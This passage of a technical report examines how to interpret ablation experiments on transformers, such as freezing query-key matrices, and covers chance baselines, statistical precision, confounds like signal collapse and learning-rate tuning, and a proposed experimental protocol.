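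Accuracy can fall to chance because the ablation destroyed the signal. The input contains the answer and the rest of the network could use it, but the altered part scrambles it or drowns it out. In Jiang's bracket transformers, deleting 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions removed 93% of the accuracy above chance when the deleted directions came from probes for nesting depth. Deleting 100 random directions removed 59%, so almost any damage on that scale would have caused much of the loss. Deleting 32 probe directions removed 83%, while deleting 32 random ones removed only 4%, which is much better evidence that the network used the probe directions.

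These causes can overlap. For example, if an ablation weakens a signal without erasing it, training may fail because the signal is too faint to learn from in the time available.

Accuracy was 49.6% both with shuffled labels and with frozen QK, but only shuffling removes the information needed for the task. (Labels have to be shuffled between episodes, because shuffling within an episode would preserve the number of examples in each class, and a network could in principle match the more common label to the larger cloud.) The construction given earlier suggests that the network with frozen QK can express a good rule, so the remaining explanations are that training failed or that the signal was damaged.

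The appendix gives the same score and margin for both networks, 49.6 ± 1.3%, which may not be a coincidence. If both networks had collapsed to the same constant answer and Chaudhry and Gadkari tested them on the same episodes, their scores would be identical. The match would then reflect the mix of labels in the test episodes and would not be evidence of a shared cause. Counting how often each network answered "class 1" would show whether both had collapsed this way.

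### Telling the causes apart

Several checks can rule out some of these causes.

| Check | Informative result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the same inputs | Scores above chance | Absent information |
| Training accuracy | High while test accuracy is at chance | A complete failure to fit the data |
| Longer training | Loss eventually falls on new data | Absent information, an inexpressible function and a signal beyond recovery |
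| Hand-built solution | Solves the task in the altered network | The same three causes |

The first check is whether the inputs contain enough information for the task, which can be tested without a network. In the Gaussian task, a rule that compares class averages scores about 79%, and freezing QK doesn't change the inputs, so the information is still there. The same check is useful when a result looks like a simple lack of information. When Chaudhry and Gadkari flipped 40% of the example labels, the intact network scored 49.7% on its training episodes. The labels were now poor evidence, but by this report's own calculation, the class-average rule would still get about 59% of such episodes right, so the network missed a weak but usable signal.

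Training accuracy is most useful when the training set is fixed. If a network memorises its training examples but guesses on new ones, gradients are reaching its trainable parts and it can change its answers. Either the inputs don't determine the answers, or the network has learned something other than the general rule. But Chaudhry and Gadkari generated new episodes throughout training, so their networks had nothing to memorise. Training accuracy was 49.8% with shuffled labels and 49.7% with frozen QK, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

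Training the frozen-QK network repeatedly on the same 100 episodes would make this check more informative. If the network couldn't fit even those, the cause would probably be a badly chosen learning rate or frozen matrices that corrupt the signal. Fitting them would show that training basically works, but it wouldn't prove that the network can express the general rule, because it could have memorised the episodes.

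Loss curves also show how performance changed during training. On a two-way choice, a network that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. In Bektursun's experiments, a frozen random transformer stayed near this value for 50,000 steps on the Rule 90 automaton, while on copying and addition its loss fell part of the way and then levelled off. The partial success on copying and addition shows that the random layers could pass some useful information to the trained parts. It doesn't show why the network failed on Rule 90, because the curve would be flat whether the network couldn't express the function or just needed much longer to start learning it.

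If training for longer eventually lowers the loss on new data, the earlier score was low because the model hadn't trained for long enough. If the loss stays flat, all four causes remain possible, although a slow start becomes less likely as the run gets longer.

If a hand-built solution, such as the one proposed earlier for the Gaussian task, works in an altered network where ordinary training reached only chance accuracy, training must have missed a solution. A hand-built solution that fails is less informative, because a better one may exist.

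### How precisely a score is known

For a network with true accuracy $p$ tested on $n$ independent trials, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy. Near 50%, this gives a margin of 9.8 percentage points for 100 trials, 3.1 points for 1,000 and 1.0 point for 10,000. A score of 50% on 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a network that is right 53% of the time. "Not significantly different from chance" is a weaker finding than "at chance", and the size of the interval shows how much weaker.

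The formula covers only random variation in the choice of test examples. Another training run might produce a different network, so researchers also need the spread between runs. Chaudhry and Gadkari report intervals over three seeds but don't state how many validation episodes they used. They report an accuracy of 49.6 ± 1.3% for the frozen-QK network. The top of that interval is about 51%, which is too low for anything like normal performance.

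An interval from three runs is unreliable, because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. The frozen-QK network's training accuracy was 49.7 ± 0.1%, which excludes 50%, but there is no reason for a network trained to predict fair coin flips to do worse than chance. The three runs probably happened to agree closely, which made the interval too narrow.

Reporting the best epoch causes a different problem, because it can make guessing look better than chance. Suppose a network makes new random guesses after each of 100 epochs, and the researcher reports the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 independent scores is 2.5 standard errors above the mean. With 1,000 test items, the reported accuracy would be about 54% instead of 50%.

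The effect is smaller on a large test set. *Flexformer* (2026), a paper on a more efficient form of attention, lists 20,000 test images for PathFinder. With that many images, the best of 100 independent sets of guesses would average 50.9%, which rounds to 0.51. Coser and colleagues report 0.50 on every seed with frozen attention, which supports the earlier suggestion that the network gave every image the same answer.

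### What accuracy can miss

Accuracy measures only how often the network's top answer is right. A network could rank every case correctly but score them all on the same side of the decision threshold. It would then answer "class 1" every time and get 50%, despite having learned nearly everything the task requires. A rank correlation between its scores and the ideal ones would show that it had ranked the cases correctly.

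Chaudhry and Gadkari knew the true log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda$, which is the ideal score, for every query, and compared it with the intact networks' outputs. On the task with two class centres, the ordinary correlation was 0.86. On the task where the classes differ only in spread, it was 0.60, but the rank correlation was 0.98, so the network put the cases in almost exactly the right order but distorted the scale. They do not report either correlation for the frozen-QK network.

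Measuring the correlation between the frozen network's output and $\Lambda$ could have detected learning that accuracy misses. Suppose the correlation were 0.03 and the output were otherwise normally distributed noise centred on the threshold. Accuracy would be about 50.8%, too close to 50% to distinguish with 10,000 trials, but the correlation would be three standard errors from zero. (This calculation is original to this report.) A result like that would make a training plateau more plausible, since the network would have started to pick up the signal.

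Loss shows partial learning best when there are many possible answers. In Dong and colleagues' retrieval task, the answer is one of 127 values. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of $\ln 127 \approx 4.8$. One that has learned to consider only the values in the current sequence, but can't tell which one belongs to the queried key, would have an average loss of about 2.5. Correct retrieval would bring the loss close to zero. If only accuracy is reported, the first two of these stages of learning can both look like failure.

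For two-way choices, loss can be less sensitive than accuracy. If a network is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and its confidence matches its accuracy, its loss is only about $2\varepsilon^2$ below $\ln 2$. One of Bektursun's two random networks got 47.4% of bits wrong on Rule 90, slightly better than guessing. The same accuracy during training would have lowered the loss from 0.693 to about 0.692, a change too small to see on a typical loss curve.

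### Chance depends on the guessing rule

A score of 50% is chance accuracy only when there are two equally likely answers and nothing in the input narrows them down. In other tasks, the researcher has to choose a guessing rule, and the choice can change the conclusion.

The retrieval task shows how much. Dong and colleagues draw the number of key-value pairs $m$ evenly from 1 to 30, then ask for the value that belongs to one of the keys. Guessing among all 127 possible values gives 0.8%, so MixiT's 11.2% looks like a real, if limited, ability to retrieve. But a network can do far better than 0.8% without matching a key to its value. If it picks one of the $m$ values in the sequence at random, it is right with probability $1/m$, and its average accuracy is

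$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{m=1}^{30}\frac1m \approx 13.3\%.$$

This baseline is new to this report, and repeated values would raise it by less than one point. With 4,000 test sequences, the margin of error on MixiT's score is about one point, so MixiT did slightly worse than this rule, and its 11.2% is not evidence of retrieval.

The baseline assumes that the test sequences follow the same sampling rule as the training sequences. This is the natural reading, since Dong and colleagues describe only one rule. But if every test sequence had contained 30 pairs, picking one of the values present at random would be right only 3.3% of the time, and an accuracy of 11.2% would be clearly better than guessing.

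Dong and colleagues also found that MixiT's accuracy fell quickly as the maximum number of pairs increased. The accuracy of guessing among the values present would also fall quickly.

| Maximum number of pairs | Guess among 127 values (%) | Guess among values present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 18 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 13 |

Both a network that never retrieves anything and one that retrieves only in short sequences should therefore show a steep decline. The average score can't rule out the second possibility either, because a network that retrieved perfectly from sequences of up to three pairs and guessed among all 127 values in longer ones would score 10.7%, close to MixiT's result. Plotting accuracy for each number of pairs, alongside $1/m$, would distinguish the two kinds of network.

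MixiT's score on k-hop induction is even harder to interpret. It got 48.6%, compared with 96.7% for frozen QK and 99.99% for the standard model. The task asks for a token from a larger vocabulary, so 48.6% can't be read as chance the way it could in a two-way choice, and Dong and colleagues don't report what guessing would score. The number of trials is also unclear. They report 100 test sequences, but one answer per sequence couldn't produce a score of 99.99%, so they probably scored many positions in each. Since answers within a sequence aren't independent, the margin of error on MixiT's score could be anywhere from about one point to ten.

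A guessing rule can also use regularities unrelated to the ability under test. Jiang's bracket task has 11 possible nesting depths, from 0 to 10, and he puts chance at 9.1%. But every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is even after an even number of brackets and odd otherwise. A network that used only the position in the sequence could narrow the depth to five or six values and score about 18%, or more if it also learned which depths are common. Some of the information a probe still finds after repeated deletion may therefore be about position.

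The baseline also affects how large an ablation's effect appears. Jiang reports the share of above-chance accuracy that a network loses,

$$\frac{\text{intact accuracy}-\text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{intact accuracy}-\text{chance}}.$$

If accuracy on the bracket task fell from 100% to 30%, the model would lose 77% of its above-chance accuracy with chance at 9.1%, or 85% with chance at 18%.

Uneven labels can raise the accuracy achievable by guessing much further. Jiang also trained networks to count open brackets in Python code, where only 7 of the 16 possible labels appeared in 2,000 samples and a few of those made up most of the samples. A network can then score fairly well by always giving the most common label. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, removes this advantage. On this task it differed from ordinary accuracy by as much as 55 points.

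## Confounds and the controls that expose them

An ablation nearly always has side effects. For example, freezing the query and key matrices also fixes the scale of the attention scores, reduces the number of trainable weights, and leaves the network with a learning rate tuned for a different network. Any of these can lower accuracy.

### Signal collapse

An attention head averages over tokens, which makes them more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 2 and 0, and each gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. Their outputs are 1.2 and 0.8, so the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.4. After eight such layers, the difference is about five millionths.

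In a real network, the weights depend on the tokens, which speeds up the collapse. Similar tokens produce similar queries, so every position reads with nearly the same weights and receives nearly the same average. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this can happen. Let $R_\ell$ be what remains of the token vectors after layer $\ell$ once their common part is subtracted. For $L$ single-head layers with nothing but attention,

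$$\|R_L\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt d}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|R_0\|^{3^L},$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weight matrices and $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. If $4\beta/\sqrt d = 1$, the bound is cubed at every layer, so a remainder of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth. The theorem covers learned weights as well as random ones.

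Transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas show that this can prevent the collapse. MLPs can slow it, while layer normalisation has no effect on it. But adding the input back doesn't always preserve the distinctions. In the two-token example, it gives 3.2 and 0.8. The difference has grown from 2 to 2.4, but the average has doubled, so the difference relative to the average shrinks by 40% per layer. After 16 layers, this relative difference is less than a thousandth of its original size.

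Yihe Dong also led the later study of frozen QK and MixiT. To test how depth affects random networks, Dong and colleagues compared MixiT with Zhong and Andreas's random transformer, which trains only its embedding and output layers. The table shows accuracy on decimal addition and, from separate language-modelling runs, the average covariance between the final vectors of different tokens.

| Layers | Addition, random transformer (%) | Addition, MixiT (%) | Covariance, random transformer | Covariance, MixiT |
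|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.0022 | 0.0009 |
| 8 | 23.5 | 100 | 0.0208 | 0.0021 |
| 16 | 22.9 | 100 | 0.0195 | 0.0015 |

Someone who had tested only the eight-layer random transformer might have concluded that addition requires trained inner layers. The two-layer result rules that out.

Dong and colleagues attribute MixiT's stability to the scale of its mixing. Its attention matrix is the identity plus small random entries, adjusted so that the weights from each position sum to one. Each token therefore mostly keeps its own vector. But MixiT also trains its MLPs and value matrices, which the random transformer leaves frozen, so the two models differ in more than scaling. Two more networks would separate these factors, one with MixiT's mixing and frozen MLPs and one with ordinary random attention and trained MLPs. Covariance also rises when vectors get longer, so cosine similarity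 would be a better measure of collapse.

Random attention can fail in the opposite way too, by putting nearly all its weight on a few arbitrary tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculate where one failure gives way to the other. For long sequences of $T$ dissimilar tokens, normalised to a standard size, the boundary lies where the initial attention scores have a standard deviation of

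$$\sqrt{2\ln T},$$

or about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Below it, attention is nearly uniform. Above it, a few tokens take most of the weight. They trained 60-layer networks from both failure regimes, and none of them learned. Networks with small query and key weights and strong skip connections (the paths that add a layer's input back) did learn.

A good starting scale for the query and key matrices isn't necessarily a good scale to freeze them at. An ordinary network can start with nearly uniform attention and sharpen it by enlarging these matrices, as Coser and colleagues saw during self-pretraining. If the matrices are frozen, the network has to sharpen attention by enlarging the vectors that enter the head. The control is to freeze the matrices at several scales, such as the default, three times the default and ten times the default, and to measure how similar the token vectors are at each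 layer before training starts. Collapse with depth is unlikely to explain the results for Chaudhry and Gadkari's two-layer network, but the scale of the frozen scores could still matter.

### Settings chosen for the intact network

A learning rate that works for the intact network may be wrong for the ablated one. The best-documented example comes from comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a state of fixed size. An earlier study concluded that recurrent networks could solve associative recall only if they were about as wide as the sequence was long. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated the comparison with a finer grid of learning rates. Mamba, a recurrent network, scored near zero at most rates and nearly perfectly within a narrow window, which the earlier grid could miss. With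 the right rate, it solved sequences much longer than its width. Attention worked across a wide range of rates, so the coarse grid had not lowered its score.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured how much of an ablation's effect was due to tuning. They removed a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, from small recurrent networks that had to recall values from 32 key-value pairs. In one type of network, accuracy was 98.3% with the convolution and 51.8% without it when both versions used the same learning rate. When each version used its own best rate, accuracy was 99.9% and 87.0%, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 13. In another type, tuning the version without the convolution raised its accuracy only from 15.1% to 17.2%, so tuning did not explain the convolution's benefit there. Boesch and Wee describe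 these results as preliminary.

Sensitivity to learning rate also varies between code bases, so the sweep has to use the same code as the ablation. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports sweeps in which recurrent state-space models tolerated a wide range of learning rates, while some hybrids with only a little attention had a narrow best range. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same between 0.0001 and 0.001.

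Among the transformer studies, Dong and colleagues searched hyperparameters most widely. Their grid for the algorithmic tasks allows 216 combinations of depth, width, heads, learning rate and batch size. But it contains only three learning rates, and MixiT did best on retrieval with the lowest, 0.0001. The lowest rate was also best for k-hop induction, where they tried two. A lower rate might have worked better on both tasks. The retrieval models also had a fixed size with four heads per layer, which gave MixiT only eight random patterns, while the search for addition settled on 64 heads per layer. These choices may partly explain MixiT's failure at retrieval.

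Each variant needs its own hyperparameter search with the same budget, and the search range should extend until the best value no longer falls at its edge. The best setting should then be rerun with new seeds, because the best of many noisy runs usually looks better than it is.

### Fewer trainable weights

Freezing a part reduces the number of weights that can learn. Dong and colleagues report that number for each model in their memorisation experiment, so a rough correction is possible. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the accuracy each model would have if each of its trainable weights stored as much as one in the standard model.

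| Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy (%) | Predicted from weight count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100 | – |
| Frozen QK | 724,352 | 69 | 92 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67 | 92 |
| Frozen MLPs | 394,880 | 19 | 50 |

By this estimate, the lost weights account for 8 of the 31 points lost by freezing QK, and 50 of the 81 points lost by freezing the MLPs. The lost weights may matter less than this, because the standard model had memorised everything and may have had spare capacity. Training a smaller standard model with about 395,000 weights would test this directly.

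One way to control for weight count is to enlarge the ablated network until it has as many trainable weights as the intact one. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's network, the query and key matrices hold a sixth of the weights in the two blocks, and widening each MLP from 512 to 640 hidden units would replace them. The other way is to freeze an unrelated part of equal size. Freezing the incoming and outgoing weights of 128 of the 512 hidden units in each MLP fixes exactly as many weights as freezing the query and key matrices. If that network still scored about 78%, the number of frozen weights could not explain the collapse.

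Dong and colleagues' retrieval results contain a stronger version of this control. The MLPs in their models have six times as many weights as the query and key matrices, yet freezing the MLPs did not hurt retrieval, while freezing the query and key matrices lowered accuracy slightly. Li and colleagues used random heads for the same purpose. At equal training time, fixing the patterns of a random quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 1.24%, compared with 0.46% for the heads they selected.

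### Parts that act through each other

Rotary encodings need queries and keys, so MixiT changed the encoding as well as the attention, and its scores reflect both changes.

A factorial design separates such changes by testing each one alone and both together. Here one combination is impossible, because MixiT can't use rotary encodings. But the standard and frozen-QK models could both train with MixiT's additive encoding. If they still retrieved as well as before, the change of encoding would be harmless, at least in models whose attention can respond to the input. MixiT's random patterns already treat positions differently, so it may not use its encoding. Training it without one would show whether it does.

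Boesch and Wee provide a complete two-by-two example. They switched off both the convolution and a term in the network's update rule that erases old content before new content is stored. The table gives recall accuracy over ten seeds, with the same learning rate throughout.

| | Without erasing term (%) | With erasing term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without convolution | 39.0 | 65.3 |
| With convolution | 95.8 | 99.2 |

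Removing the erasing term from the complete network lowers the score by 3 points, and removing the convolution lowers it by 34. Removing both lowers it by 60, far more than the sum of the separate drops. Removing only one part at a time would have made the erasing term look almost irrelevant.

Boesch and Wee conclude that the erasing term contributes much less once the convolution is present. That is true in percentage points, but scores near 100% have little room to rise. The term cuts the error rate by a larger proportion with the convolution (from 4.2% to 0.8%) than without it (from 61% to 35%). Whether two parts interact can therefore depend on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of errors. A harder task that keeps scores in every condition away from 0% and 100% makes the question easier to settle.

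A component that one architecture needs may also be unnecessary in another, where a different part does the same job. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer failed at associative recall but succeeded once they added a simple convolution. The convolution can give each token information about the tokens before it, which would otherwise require a previous-token head in an additional layer. The claim that recall needs two layers of attention therefore holds only for transformers without another way to mix neighbouring tokens.

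### Adaptation around the frozen part

When a network with frozen matrices succeeds, other parts may have reshaped its attention. The documented case is the induction head in Dong and colleagues' frozen-QK model. Its random query and key matrices don't match tokens until training adjusts the vectors they receive, so the learned part of the matching rule lies outside those matrices. The model's 97% therefore doesn't show that retrieval works without learned matching.

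Measuring attention patterns before and after training shows whether the network has built a matching head around the frozen matrices. On the retrieval task, this can be measured by the share of attention that the final token gives to the correct value. With 30 pairs and a query, the sequence has 61 tokens, so uniform attention would give the correct value a 1.6% share. If the share starts near that level and ends near 100%, the network has built a matching head. If the share stays low but the network still solves the task, that suggests another method, such as collecting all the pairs and looking up the answer in an MLP.

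To confirm that the change in patterns matters, a researcher can record the untrained network's patterns on each test input and insert them into the trained network. If accuracy collapses, the trained network depends on patterns that training changed, even though the frozen matrices stayed the same.

The same measurements help interpret a failure. Chaudhry and Gadkari don't report attention patterns for their frozen network. If the patterns changed substantially while accuracy stayed at 50%, training was at least altering what the heads attended to. If they hardly changed, the trainable parts may have received too little signal to adapt.

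### Unfamiliar inputs after training

Removing a part from a finished network can give later layers vectors unlike those they received in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues addressed a similar problem with image classifiers in 2019. Researchers used to test a method for finding important pixels by deleting the pixels it selected and checking whether accuracy fell. But an image with missing pixels is unlike any training image, so accuracy might fall whichever pixels they deleted. Hooker and colleagues also deleted the selected pixels from the training images and trained a new network on the altered images. Several popular methods then did no better than a random choice of pixels.

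The equivalent for attention is to remove a head and continue training, while training the intact network for the same number of extra steps. Li and colleagues' results show that continued training makes a large difference. Replacing a quarter of the heads at the end of training raised perplexity by over 8%, but replacing them at the midpoint raised it by less than 1%. Even if the network recovers after retraining, the original network may have used the head.

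Also in 2019, Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced a control that needs no retraining. They reset one layer of a trained network to the values it had before training, then separately gave the layer new random values. Many layers could be reset to their starting values with little loss of performance, but few could be given new random values with as little loss. Both replacements are random matrices of ordinary size, but the rest of the network developed alongside the original values.

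Resetting the query and key matrices tests whether a trained network needs what those matrices learned. If accuracy survives a reset to their starting values but not to fresh random values, the network can do without the learned changes but needs those particular starting values. In Dong and colleagues' frozen-QK model, the matrices are already at their starting values, so only the reset to fresh random values is informative. It should destroy retrieval, because the value matrices and embeddings have adapted to the original values.

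### Seeds and tasks where nothing should happen

Some networks either solve a task completely or stay at chance, depending on the random seed. Boesch and Wee studied a recurrent network that had to remember four key-value pairs through a long run of distractors. It scored 2.1%, where chance was 1.9%. The same architecture reached 100% when they trained it with a curriculum based on the distance between the pairs and the query. With extra supervision but no curriculum, 1 of 10 seeds solved the task, compared with 7 of 10 with the curriculum. At a success rate of 1 in 10, three seeds without the curriculum would all fail 73% of the time.

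For results of this kind, the success rate is more informative than the average accuracy. Chaudhry and Gadkari's intact network learned with all three seeds and the frozen one with none. If freezing made no difference and three of the six runs were bound to succeed, all three would fall in the same version 10% of the time. With five seeds per version and the same all-or-none split, that chance would drop to 0.8%. Average training times can also mislead when they leave out failed runs, so Hampton and colleagues also report an average that counts each failed run at the 50,000-epoch limit. Their plain network's average rises from 44,100 epochs for the two successful runs to 48,820 for all ten.

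Researchers should also test an ablation on a task it ought not to affect. Chaudhry and Gadkari found that removing their network's positional encoding made almost no difference, and neither did reordering the examples (78.0%). These runs show that their code can remove a part without breaking the network. They have no such check for frozen QK, because every task they tried it on ended at chance. Dong and colleagues' frozen-QK model reached 100% on modular addition, the same as the standard model, and 97.4% on judging whether brackets balance, compared with the standard model's 95.8%, so their freeze doesn't disable training in general.

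A suitable task for Chaudhry and Gadkari's network would be to report the more common label among 31 examples. Uniform attention can average the labels, so random queries and keys should not prevent the network from learning this task. If the frozen network still failed, the cause would be a bug in the code or an unsuitable training recipe.

A network can score above chance on recall by favouring certain values, so successful runs also need a control. Boesch and Wee reassign the values to different keys in the test sequences but still score against the original answers. A network that looks up the value paired with each key will give the new value, so its score must drop to chance.

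### A protocol for one claim

The claim that a task needs learned query-key matching implies both that attention must select tokens by their content and that the matrices doing the selecting must be trained. Chaudhry and Gadkari's Gaussian task is a good example because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the intact network reaches about 78%, and no rule can do much better than 79%.

| Run | Result if the claim is true | What a different result would mean |
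|---|---|---|
| 1. Intact network | About 78% | The recipe is too weak to test anything |
| 2. Run 1 with each head's pattern averaged over inputs after training | Large fall | This network doesn't rely on selecting by content |
| 3. Uniform attention from the start | 50% | The task doesn't need matching |
| 4. Frozen QK at three scales | 50% at every scale | The matrices needn't be learned |
| 5. Frozen QK with MLPs widened to 640 units | 50% | If only this version succeeds, the others had too few trainable weights |
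| 6. 128 MLP units frozen in each layer | About 78% | Freezing this many weights does harm wherever they are |
| 7. QK copied from run 1 and frozen, the rest new | About 78% | The learned matrices are no help without the parts they trained with |
| 8. As run 7, with the copied entries shuffled | 50% | The size of the weights matters, not what they learned |
| 9. Intact and frozen-QK networks on the majority-label task | Near 100% for both | The freeze or the recipe breaks training in general |

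Every version should use the same positional encoding. Each would be trained with three seeds at each of six learning rates, then with ten new seeds at the best rate, which makes 28 training runs per version. Run 2 needs no training, run 4 has three versions and run 9 has two, so there are 11 versions to train and 308 training runs in total. That is about a third as many as Hampton and colleagues did on networks of similar width.

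Run 1 has to come first, because the other runs would be uninformative if the baseline never learned to use attention. Run 3 should follow, because it could settle the matter with the least work. The averaging solution described earlier needs only uniform attention, so Run 3 should reach about 79% if training finds that solution. The claim would then be false for this task, and the remaining question would be why training fails with frozen QK, since a frozen network can also produce uniform attention.

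If runs 3, 4 and 5 all stayed at 50% while the others came out as predicted, the results would support the claim at this size and with this recipe. The frozen networks should still train for several times as long before anyone accepts it, because a chance score can have other causes, such as a long plateau.

A third outcome is that run 3 fails but run 4 succeeds. The task would then need attention that responds to content, but the query and key matrices could stay random. Dong and colleagues' retrieval results look like this, although a fair test of the fixed attention pattern would use more heads and lower learning rates.
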